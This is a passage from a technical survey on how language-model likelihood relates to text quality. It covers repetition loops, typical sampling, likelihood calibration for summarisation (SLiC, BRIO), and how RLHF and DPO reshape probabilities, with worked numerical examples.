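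Likelihood and ratings were positively correlated across texts ranging from gibberish to good prose, but this did not yield a good rule for choosing texts. A further experiment helps explain why. Zhang and colleagues paired continuations from each token-by-token method with plain samples that had the same total log-likelihood. Raters clearly preferred the continuations from temperature sampling at 0.7, although the results for other methods were less clear. Texts with equal likelihood can therefore differ in quality, perhaps partly because of how the probability is distributed over the tokens. For example, a 30-token text has a total log-probability of −60 if every token has −2. The total is the same if 28 tokens have −1.5 and two have −9, but those two tokens are about one-in-8,000 choices, and either could ruin the sentence. Temperature sampling at 0.7 makes such choices much rarer, while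 selective sampling uses only the total.

The other likely cause is that every prompt had the same cutoff. When half of a prompt's samples lay above the cutoff, the method discarded that half and kept the worse ones. A cutoff fitted to each prompt might have done better, so the poor ratings are stronger evidence against this method than against using whole-text likelihood in general. The 2021 version of the paper omits selective sampling and the figure of −58 but keeps the likelihood trap.

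### Why very likely text repeats itself

The Falcons continuation reached −14 by copying, and copying becomes more probable the longer it goes on. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) repeated phrases and found that, for the vast majority, a model gave each repetition a higher probability than the one before. This held regardless of the phrase's length, and even for phrases sampled at random.

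They then had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase.

| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
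| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Human text with a perplexity of 12.38 has an average log-probability of −2.52 per token, so 200 tokens have a log-likelihood of about −503. At the perplexity of greedy decoding, the total is about −81. Once each token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, another 100 tokens lower the log-likelihood by only 1.0, less than one average token of human text does. A loop is therefore one of the most probable ways to reach a required length. If the text can end early, stopping may be even more probable. On one prompt, beam search with a width of 64 or more ended the text immediately, much as exact search does in translation.

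Plain sampling had the opposite problem of producing passages less probable than human text, with oddities such as "umidauda", apparently the name of a new bird species. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling to avoid both problems, and in their tests its perplexity was closest to that of human text.

Holtzman and colleagues also looked at probability token by token and found that human text rarely stays highly predictable for long before a less probable, more informative word appears. They conjectured that this is a basic property of language, since people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a larger model trained in the same way would still give its highest probabilities to dull text.

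### Information and entropy

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed a way to say how predictable good text should be. In information theory, the information content of a text is its negative log-likelihood, so improbable texts carry more information. The entropy of a distribution *p* is the average information content of texts drawn from it:

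$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y)$$

For example, with the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a head carries 0.105 units of information in natural logarithms and a tail carries 2.303, so the entropy of 100 tosses is 32.5. A run with ten tails carries exactly that amount, while the most probable run, all heads, carries only 10.5.

Meister and colleagues applied the same measure to text. Their expected information hypothesis holds that text seems human-like when its information content is within some distance ε of the entropy of human language:

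$$H(p) - \varepsilon \;\le\; -\log p(y) \;\le\; H(p) + \varepsilon$$

Text below this interval is too predictable and seems boring, and text above it is hard to follow. Nobody knows the true distribution *p* of human text, so the researchers substituted a model's distribution and estimated its entropy for each prompt from 100 plain samples. If entropy changes with the prompt, that would also explain why a single cutoff worked badly for selective sampling.

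They tested the hypothesis on stories from a version of GPT-2 and news summaries from another model, BART. For each task, they generated texts with greedy decoding, several kinds of beam search, minimum Bayes risk decoding, and plain, top-k and top-p sampling. Five people scored each text from 0 to 7 on two criteria, such as fluency and naturalness. They set ε to one standard deviation of the information content of the model's own samples.

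The information content of the human-written texts and the best-rated outputs clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated outputs tended to carry much less information. The researchers took the human text and the three best-rated outputs for each prompt, and a significantly larger share of these fell inside the interval than of plain samples. Texts inside the interval also had higher average ratings than texts outside it. Dividing information by length gave the same trends, so length alone does not explain them.

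In their abstract, Meister and colleagues call this evidence "preliminary". They tested only English and only two tasks, and fewer than 5% of the texts lay on the improbable side of the interval, which they acknowledge is too few to represent that region. They mainly showed that people dislike text that is too probable, and loops from greedy decoding and beam search would be enough to produce that result. It is plausible that people also dislike text that is too improbable, given how nonsense scores, but the study hardly tested this.

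Being near the entropy isn't enough to make a text good, either. The average information content of plain samples is the model's entropy by definition, yet Zhang and colleagues found that people rated them poorly. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, compared decoding methods across five tasks and found the same for summaries, where plain samples averaged 1.8 out of 7 and beam search with a width of 5 averaged 5.2. For stories, the order reversed. With the medium-sized GPT-2, greedy decoding produced repetitive text in 98.5% of stories and plain sampling in 0.1%, and raters scored even the worst sampling method above the best of greedy decoding and beam search in nearly all cases. Quality mostly rose with probability in translation and summarisation, and fell with it in story writing. A developer therefore can't use a rating curve from GPT-2's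 news continuations to find the peak for another task.

### Typical sampling

In information theory, the typical set contains the sequences whose average information per symbol is close to the long-run average of the process that generates them. As sequences get longer, this set accounts for nearly all the probability, yet it often excludes the single most probable sequence, as in the coin example.

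Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, point out that plain sampling from a model that never stops writing already draws from the typical set, but the results are poor because the model only approximates human language. Their method applies a stricter condition at every word, sampling only from words whose information content is close to the entropy of the model's distribution at that point.

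The textbook example with four possible next words shows how this differs from choosing the most probable word. The probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 have an entropy of 1.21. The most probable word, "all", carries 0.82 units of information. The word "the" carries 1.11, which is closer to the entropy, so it counts as more typical.

In tests on stories and summaries, locally typical sampling was competitive with top-k and top-p sampling in quality and consistently produced fewer degenerate repetitions. Its output was about as repetitive as human text. Applying a condition to each word can rule out both a long run of predictable words and a single very unlikely one, which could cancel out if the condition applied only to the total.

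### Repetition in models of 2025 and 2026

Larger models and better training data have made loops less common in ordinary chat models, but they came back with reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. They counted a solution as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 units of text, appeared at least 20 times. At low temperatures, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its solutions and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, although QwQ-32B, whose solutions it had learned from, looped in only 4%. Several instruction-tuned models that write shorter solutions hardly looped.

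Pipis and colleagues trace part of the problem to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the training solutions move forward 70% of the time and go back to restate something 30% of the time, and the model hasn't learned which of five possible forward steps is right, so it gives each one 14%. Restating, at 30%, is then the most probable step, so greedy decoding restates, returns to the same choice and restates again. Split probability is also why a good translation with many wordings can lose to a bad one. Raising the temperature breaks most loops, but the model still gives the right step too little probability. In a small artificial version of the task, the trained model needed 67 steps on average at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

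The feedback that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2 also persists. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences repeated up to 200 times. The median odds that the next token would continue the repetition rose to between about 400 to 1 and 65 million to 1. They also found that top-p sampling can make a loop inescapable. With a threshold of 0.9, top-p removes every alternative once the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9. If this happens at every token of the repeated text, the loop runs until the model reaches its length limit. Half the sentences reached that stage after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. Plain sampling always leaves some chance of escape, though it may be tiny.

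How often models loop in normal use depends on the kind of text. With the developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose and Llama-3.1-8B in 7%. For structured output such as tables, lists and data files, their rates were 21% and 16%. Three other models ranged from 1% to 34% on structured output. These are all fairly small open models, and the largest current systems may loop less.

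Developers can lower the probability of tokens that would extend a repetition. Under the recommended settings, 319 of 1,800 structured outputs from five models looped until they hit the length limit. A widely used penalty called DRY, which grows with the length of the repeated passage, reduced that number to 150. Chen and Wang added a second penalty that grows with the number of repetitions, and no output looped to the limit. But DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because a correct derivation often requires repeating the same expression. The second penalty on its own kept the original accuracy and left one output looping to the limit.

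## Summaries: log-probability as a predictor of human choice, and training it to rank better

A summary leaves its writer more freedom than a translation does, but less than a story does. Wiher and colleagues found that people's ratings of summaries mostly rose with probability, but their comparison was easy because it included very poor summaries from plain sampling. Choosing among several samples from one model is harder because the candidates tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

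In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested log-probability on this harder comparison. They took Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster, and trained language models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to predict those summaries (the supervised models). Paid labellers then chose the better of two summaries of a post, and the researchers trained reward models to predict these choices. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train models to write summaries that earn a high reward (the feedback models). Labellers preferred the smaller feedback model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

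### Agreement with labellers

For each test, Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries that a single model had written for the same post at temperature 0.7. They counted how often each metric ranked the labeller's choice higher. Random guessing would match the labeller half the time.

| Favoured summary | Samples from 1.3B supervised model | Samples from 6.7B supervised model | Samples from 6.7B feedback model |
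|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller's choice | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Higher reward (6.7B reward model) | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Higher log-probability (6.7B supervised model) | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Higher ROUGE (word overlap with the author's summary) | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Longer | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| More copied from the post | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |

On samples from the smallest model, log-probability predicted human choices somewhat better than ROUGE did. On samples from the larger supervised model, it did worse than picking the longer summary, and on the feedback model's samples it did no better than guessing (the standard error is about 2 percentage points). Log-probabilities computed with the smaller supervised model matched human choices 58.7%, 54.5% and 48.0% of the time on the three sets of samples, so a larger scoring model did not reliably help.

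### Why agreement falls as the summaries improve

One reason is that better models produce fewer easy pairs. Suppose that in 20% of pairs one summary has an obvious fault, such as a garbled sentence, and that log-probability is higher for the better summary in 90% of these. In the other 80%, both summaries read well, and log-probability is higher for the labeller's choice only 45% of the time. Overall agreement is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 45% = 54%. If a better model cuts the share of faulty pairs to 5%, agreement falls to 47%, even though the rate for each kind of pair is unchanged. These numbers are invented, but the explanation fits the measured agreement rates. Labellers agreed with one another less on the feedback model's samples (though that figure has a standard error of 5.9 points), and the reward model's agreement fell too.

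The reward model still did better than guessing, so labellers' choices between those summaries were predictable to some degree. Log-probability failed to predict them partly because of length. The shorter summary had the higher log-probability in 70% to 74% of the Reddit pairs, as expected of a sum over tokens, while labellers leaned slightly towards the longer one.

The agreement rates give a rough estimate of how much this matters. For samples from the 6.7B supervised model, labellers chose the longer summary in 56.9% of pairs, and log-probability favoured it in 26.4%. If length were the only connection between the two choices, they would agree in 0.569 × 0.264 + 0.431 × 0.736 = 47% of pairs. They actually agreed in 54.3%, so log-probability carried some information about quality that its bias towards short summaries partly hid. The same calculation gives 48% for both the smallest model's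 samples and the feedback model's. Actual agreement was 61.9% for the smallest model's samples but only 47.3% for the feedback model's, where log-probability added nothing beyond its preference for short summaries.

This can happen without any feedback training. Stiennon and colleagues also tested news summaries from a supervised model trained on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles and their published bullet-point highlights. Labellers preferred the summary with the higher log-probability in 47.6% of pairs, and choosing by length alone would match their preferences in about 47%.

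Feedback training may also make a low log-probability a sign of quality among the feedback model's samples. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when a summary was more probable under the new model than under the supervised one. A summary that is improbable under the supervised model is therefore worth producing only if its reward is high. Log-probability and the reward model did agree less often on the feedback model's samples, 44.7% of the time compared with 54.5% for the supervised model's. But the reward model tends to favour longer summaries more than log-probability does, and this difference would account for most of the shortfall below 50%.

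### Imitation models and preference models

If length were the whole problem, averaging the log-probability per token should solve it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ranked outputs this way, and found that averaging helped a great deal when outputs differed in length. They worked at Anthropic with models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and compared two ways of learning from the same pairs of better and worse outputs:

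- An imitation model trains only on the better output of each pair, as ordinary text prediction. To rank new outputs, it uses their mean log-probability per token.
- A preference model (another name for a reward model) trains on both outputs and learns to give the better one a higher score.

On Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, the preference models ranked far more accurately than the imitation models. The choice of training text doesn't explain the gap, because the imitation models had trained on summaries people preferred. Nor does summing log-probabilities, because length normalisation had removed the direct penalty on longer texts. An imitation model never learns what makes the rejected summary worse. Askell and colleagues also point out that training it only on the very best examples leaves few to learn from, while training it on more means imitating mediocre ones.

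The result was different for code, where mean log-probability ranked samples about as well as a preference model did. The researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions with automatic tests and had models write new versions from the descriptions. They ranked 100 samples for each test function and calculated how often the top-ranked of *k* samples passed its tests. Mean log-probability and the preference model also performed similarly on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage.

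Askell and colleagues conclude that preference models help most when quality is a matter of degree, and add little when an output is simply right or wrong. But they mention that in other researchers' work on mathematics problems, where answers are right or wrong, a model trained to check solutions improved faster with more data than one trained to imitate them. Askell and colleagues suggest that their own imitation models had an advantage because they had already trained on a lot of Python code. The amount of good text a model has learned from may therefore matter as much as the kind of task. The preference models also weren't consistently reliable on code, and in some tests, choosing the highest-scoring output from a larger set gave a worse result.

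### Training better outputs to be more likely

One remedy is to use a separate preference model. Another is to train the language model so that its own likelihood ranks outputs better, which is the second meaning of "calibration" introduced earlier.

*BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows why summarization models need training to rank summaries. Liu and colleagues had BART write several summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article and kept the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores, which averaged 54.0 and 33.5 for single-word overlap. BART gave the higher-scoring summary the higher probability in only 54.8% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains one reference summary per article. Ordinary training raises the probability of that reference but doesn't compare other summaries with each other, though the model has to choose among them when it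 writes.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), at Google, supplied the missing comparisons in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. Their method, sequence likelihood calibration or SLiC, adds a stage after ordinary training:

1. Train a model on the reference texts in the usual way, and keep the version with the lowest perplexity on held-out examples.
2. Have this model generate several candidates for each training input. The recommended recipe uses beam search with a width of 15.
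3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference.
4. Pick pairs of candidates and train the model to make the more similar one more likely.
5. Add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions on the reference text.

The similarity score in step 3 comes from the model's internal representations of the candidate and the reference. For every span of one, two, four or eight tokens in the candidate, the method finds the most similar span in the reference, and averages these similarities to get a precision. It then does the same from the reference to the candidate to get a recall, and combines the two. A very short candidate may have high precision, but its recall will be low because it leaves out so much of the reference. The method can therefore teach the model to treat texts that stop too early as bad candidates.

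For step 4, the loss that worked best was a ranking loss:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; \beta - \log P(y_+ \mid x) + \log P(y_- \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y₊* is the candidate closer to the reference, *y₋* is the other one, and β is a margin, which Zhao and colleagues set to 10 for their final models. The loss is zero only when the log-likelihood of the better candidate is at least 10 higher than that of the other. Below are some invented values for two candidates:

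| Stage | Better candidate | Worse candidate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −14 | −11 | 13 |
| Order corrected | −12 | −15 | 7 |
| Margin reached | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| Margin reached another way | −20 | −30 | 0 |

At first the worse candidate is about 20 times as probable as the better one. Training continues after the order is right, until the better candidate is at least 22,000 times as probable. Step 5 is useful because the loss depends only on the gap between the two values, so it can be zero even when both candidates have become very improbable, as the last row shows. Even so, about 85% of the improvement remained when Zhao and colleagues left the penalty out.

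The margin is a training setting, so a ratio of 22,000 to 1 doesn't measure how often people would choose the better candidate. They might choose it only 60% of the time.

BRIO works similarly. It ranks candidate summaries by ROUGE and trains the model's length-normalised log-likelihoods to follow that ranking. It compares every pair of candidates, with a larger margin for those further apart in the ranking, and keeps the ordinary training loss on the reference summary. In Liu and colleagues' test, the trained model gave the higher-ROUGE summary the higher probability in 79.6% of pairs, up from 54.8% before this training.

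### Wider beams and more samples

If likelihood ranks candidates well, a wider search for likely text should no longer make the summaries worse. Liu and colleagues tested this on CNN/DailyMail by widening the beam from 4 to 100. BART's ROUGE score for single words fell from 44.3 to 42.8, a decline also seen in translation. With BRIO training, the score rose from 47.8 to 48.2.

Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast on Reddit stories. As the beam widened from 1 to 20, the original model's score fell from 27.8 to 24.1, while the SLiC model's stayed between 30.0 and 30.3. They also tried likelihood best-of-N with up to 20 samples, drawn with top-p sampling. For this test, they used a variant of the loss that maximises the candidates' expected similarity to the reference. They ranked the samples by length-normalised log-likelihood before SLiC and by summed log-likelihood after it. The table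 shows ROUGE scores for single words. XSum consists of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and SAMSum consists of chat conversations.

| Dataset | Before SLiC: greedy | One sample | Most probable of 20 | After SLiC: greedy | One sample | Most probable of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 45.1 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| XSum | 46.2 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 47.2 |
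| Reddit stories | 27.8 | 25.3 | 21.9 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 31.0 |
| SAMSum | 52.9 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

Before SLiC, the most probable of 20 samples scored below greedy decoding on all four datasets. On Reddit stories it also scored below a single random sample, despite length normalisation. After SLiC, the most probable sample beat a single random sample on every dataset and matched or slightly beat greedy decoding. Choosing the most probable of N samples can therefore work if training teaches the model to assign higher likelihood to better outputs.

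SLiC also reduced other symptoms of poor ranking. On CNN/DailyMail, turning off length normalisation in beam search lowered the original model's score from 44.7 to 39.4, but made almost no difference after SLiC (46.5 and 46.4). The share of Reddit summaries that immediately repeated a phrase fell from 0.90% for the original model with normalisation to 0.03% for the SLiC model without it. The improvement in ROUGE held for models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. On CNN/DailyMail, a 200-million-parameter model with SLiC scored 46.3, while the best score for an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model was 45.5.

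BRIO removed a kind of junk that summaries pick up from the training data. Of the 11,490 reference summaries in the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 contained "click here", left over from a link on the web page. BART wrote the phrase in 96 of its summaries, and the BRIO model in none. Liu and colleagues think that candidates with the phrase rarely had high ROUGE scores, so the training made them less probable. Yoshida and colleagues blame this kind of junk for bad modes, and the ranking loss reduced it without anyone having to identify it.

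### Whether likelihood then measures quality

These gains are in similarity to a reference summary. Zhao and colleagues reported ROUGE scores for their summaries, not human ratings, and ROUGE predicts human judgement poorly. In Stiennon and colleagues' news comparisons, it agreed with labellers on 55.2% of pairs, when chance agreement would be 50%. A model whose likelihood ranked summaries exactly as ROUGE does would agree with the labellers no more often on those pairs.

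Trying a different similarity measure only partly answers this objection. Zhao and colleagues measured similarity with internal representations to avoid training on the same metric they reported, and got almost the same ROUGE improvement as when they trained on ROUGE directly. Liu and colleagues replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, which compares meanings using another language model's representations, and found that training on either metric improved both. These results make it unlikely that the gains came from a quirk of one formula. But all of these metrics score a summary by its similarity to the reference, so a fault in the reference affects them all.

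The CNN/DailyMail references have serious faults. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, while copying the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23. Longer summaries tended to get higher ratings, but the copied sentences were still slightly ahead after adjusting for length, at 5.68. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the copied sentences won by at least 3 points. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because the highlights used as references were written for readers who had seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that was not in the article. Training a model to assign higher likelihood to summaries that are more similar to such references can reward it for making the same omissions and for adding unsupported details.

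The improved ranking is also coarse. BRIO's 79.6% comes from pairing the best candidate with the worst. When Liu and colleagues ranked 16 of a model's own summaries by likelihood and by ROUGE, the average rank correlation was 0.05 for BART and 0.18 for BRIO, where 1 would mean identical orders. BRIO's correlation was 0.28 on summaries from a different model, PEGASUS, so the improvement was not limited to its own summaries. A developer choosing between two of the better candidates would still gain much less than the 79.6% suggests.

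In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) replaced similarity with human preference, using the 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to predict which of two summaries a labeller would choose, and it was right for 73.2% of held-out pairs. They then drew eight summaries per Reddit post from a 770-million-parameter model and ran a knockout tournament among them, using the 11-billion-parameter model to pick each winner. They applied the ranking loss to the winner and loser of each match, with a margin of 1.

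People compared four summaries of each of 100 posts. They chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time, the post author's own 13%, the supervised model's 5%, and 5% for the summary from a model trained further on only the winner of each tournament. This last model and SLiC-HF had both learned from the same ranking model's judgements. As in Askell and colleagues' experiments, learning from the contrast between better and worse outputs worked much better than imitating the better ones.

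SLiC-HF also made the summaries longer, at about 38 words on average, compared with 24 for the supervised model and 27 for the authors' own summaries. People still clearly preferred SLiC-HF when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. SLiC-HF won 66% of comparisons against the model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its summaries were about four words longer, and at similar lengths the two did about equally well. A simpler version, which trained directly on the published human comparisons without a ranking model, produced summaries that kept getting longer throughout training.

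ROUGE for single words fell slightly under this training, from 35.1 to 34.7, although people liked the summaries much more. SLiC raises ROUGE when the training score is similarity to a reference, but can lower it when the score is human preference. The choice of score therefore affects which summaries the trained model makes most probable, and a model that predicts human preferences can also score summaries badly. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model also scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about 42% of cases.

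Such faults matter more as training pushes harder towards a high score. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries heavily against an earlier reward model, people's ratings rose at first and then fell, and eventually higher reward went with lower human preference. When they optimised for ROUGE instead, by choosing the best of up to 2,048 samples, quality also rose and then fell, but it peaked earlier and at a lower level. A likelihood trained to follow either score would probably share its weaknesses. Direct preference optimisation, a later method that also trains likelihoods on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, depends in the same way on the preferences it is given.

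## A preference-tuned Llama 2: how tuning changes what likelihood means

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to write better summaries by rewarding high scores from a reward model and subtracting a penalty for drifting from the original model. Many chat models have since had this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer then has two likelihoods for every text, one from the tuned model and one from the starting model, which is usually a base model with some further training on example answers.

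### How tuning reshapes the probabilities

Write *p(y)* for the probability of a text under the starting model, *q(y)* for its probability under the tuned model and *r(y)* for its reward. RLHF tries to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average, over the texts that the tuned model writes:

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The second term is the penalty, and β sets its strength. The distribution that does best on this objective has a simple form:

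$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Perfect tuning would therefore multiply each text's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Here is an invented prompt with three possible answers and β = 1:

| Answer | Probability before tuning | Reward | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.16 |
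| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 |

Answer B has the highest reward and is three times as probable as before, but A is still more than four times as probable as B. A developer who picks the most probable answer gets A. B would overtake it only if β were below about 0.40, which would make the penalty weaker. Taking logarithms separates the two ingredients of the tuned likelihood:

$$\log q(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

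### Why averages should trade off

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, apply this equation to large sets of texts. Each text corresponds to one toss in a typical run of coin tosses. The average log-likelihood of a large set of samples is almost certain to be close to minus the tuned model's entropy, and a set whose average is close to that value is called typical.

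For *N* samples, the chance that the average misses the fixed value by ε or more is at most *V*/(*N*ε²), where *V* is the variance of the log-likelihood. If log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 50, for example, the average of 2,000 samples misses by 5 or more at most 5% of the time. Since the average of log *q* is nearly constant, the average of the right-hand side must be too:

$$\text{average of } \log p(y) + \frac{\text{average of } r(y)}{\beta} \approx \text{constant}$$

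If one typical set has an average log *p* that is 10 lower than another's, its average reward must be 10β higher.

This argument doesn't guarantee that large sets will differ in this way. With plain sampling, average log *p* and average reward also settle near fixed values. The small random differences that remain have the same correlation as single texts, because averaging independent samples doesn't change a correlation. Seeing a trade-off requires shifting the averages, which Tan and colleagues did by using different sampling methods and temperatures. But a lower temperature also raises the average of log *q*, so the constant can change between settings. Whether the trade-off holds across settings therefore has to be tested by experiment.

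### The Llama 2 experiment

Tan and colleagues used three published 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 family: a starting model, a reward model for helpfulness and a model tuned with RLHF. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 prompts twice in each of 25 settings, which combined five sampling methods with five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. This gave 50,000 texts. For each text they computed the reward and the summed log-likelihood under the starting model.

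Among single texts, the rank correlation between log-likelihood and reward was 0.38, so more likely texts tended to get higher rewards. The researchers built 2,000 large sets from each setting by sampling its texts at random with replacement. Across these sets, the correlation between average log-likelihood and average reward was −0.93. Higher temperatures gave lower average likelihood and higher average reward.

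A trend that reverses when data are grouped is called Simpson's paradox. It can happen with only six texts:

| Setting | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature: log-likelihood | −100 | −60 | −20 | −60 |
| Low temperature: reward | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| High temperature: log-likelihood | −110 | −70 | −30 | −70 |
| High temperature: reward | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

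Within each temperature setting, more likely texts always have higher rewards, and the rank correlation over all six texts is 0.83. But moving to the high temperature lowers every log-likelihood by 10 and raises every reward by 0.5, so the setting with the lower average likelihood has the higher average reward.

The correlation of −0.93 is based on less evidence than 50,000 independent sets would provide. The sets are all redrawn from the same 25 collections, and sets from one collection have nearly the same averages, so the correlation in effect compares 25 points. Length may also contribute to the negative correlation, since longer answers tend to have lower summed log-likelihoods and higher rewards.

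Tan and colleagues found the same reversal in an artificial example with 1,000 texts, where the correlation was 0.43 for single texts and −0.92 for typical sets. They had to construct the sets to cover a wide range of average likelihoods so that they would differ enough. They also repeated the main experiment with a Mistral model tuned by another method, direct preference optimisation, and found a correlation of −0.97. For this experiment, they calculated the reward from a text's likelihoods under the tuned and starting models. A higher likelihood under the starting model lowers the reward, so part of the negative correlation results from how the reward was calculated.

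These results don't show whether the likelier of two answers to the same prompt is better or worse. The trade-off is between averages over thousands of texts, and it uses the starting model's likelihood and a reward model's scores instead of human judgments. The positive correlation for single texts combines answers to 1,000 prompts, so it may arise because some prompts have answers that are both more predictable and better rewarded than the answers to other prompts.

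### What the ratio of two likelihoods measures

Rearranging the equation for log *q* gives the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so ranking the answers by the ratio of tuned to starting likelihood also ranks them by reward. In the example with three answers, the logarithms of the ratios are 0.15 for A, 1.15 for B and −0.85 for C. Each is 0.85 below the answer's reward, and B now comes first. Because *Z* depends on the prompt, the ratio cannot be used to compare answers to different prompts.

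Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this into a training method, usually called DPO. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, because it puts the expression for *r* straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the unknown log *Z* cancels:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\beta\left[\log \frac{q(y_1)}{p(y_1)} - \log \frac{q(y_2)}{p(y_2)}\right]\right)}$$

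The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. Ideally both come from the starting model.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each response under the starting model, which stays fixed, and under a copy of it that will be trained.
3. Use the formula to get the probability of the choice people made. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.
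4. Adjust the copy to lower the loss, and repeat.

DPO adjusts the model more for pairs that the implied rewards rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning in tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### How rarely tuning corrects the order

DPO rewards a change relative to the starting model, and a response can gain on its rival without overtaking it. The table follows one invented pair with β = 0.1:

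| Stage | Log-likelihood of preferred response | Log-likelihood of rejected response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −60 | −40 | 0.69 |
| Gap halved, order still wrong | −55 | −45 | 0.31 |
| Order corrected | −48 | −52 | 0.09 |
| Order corrected, both less likely | −65 | −75 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the loss has fallen by more than half, but the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. For this pair, the preferred response becomes more probable only when the loss drops below 0.13.

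Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often real models give the preferred response the higher likelihood. They called this share the ranking accuracy. For most common sets of comparisons it was below 60%, before and after tuning. The results for Llama 2 7B and its preference-tuned chat version are nearly the same:

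| Comparisons | Average per token: base | Average per token: chat | Sum: base | Sum: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (assistant replies) | 52.1% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 46.2% |
| Alpaca Farm (answers to instructions) | 53.0% | 53.4% | 42.1% | 40.2% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit replies) | 44.9% | 43.9% | 23.8% | 23.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct (model-written answers) | 93.6% | 94.5% | 77.9% | 75.4% |

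Summed likelihood does worse than the 50% that guessing would give, because the preferred response is usually longer. The last row is an exception, but the base model was already right 93.6% of the time there, so tuning contributed little. Most of the responses came from people or from other models, and a model might rank its own samples somewhat better or worse.

Perfect tuning would make the ranking far better. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal tuned model multiplies the starting odds between two responses by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If three quarters of raters prefer a response, their odds are 3 to 1. With β = 0.1, ideal tuning then multiplies the starting odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is enough to reverse most mistakes. With β = 1, it multiplies them by only 3. The researchers didn't know the β used for each published model, so they tried a range of values.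 For Llama 2 Chat on Alpaca Farm, the median ideal accuracy with per-token averages was 97%, but they measured 53%.

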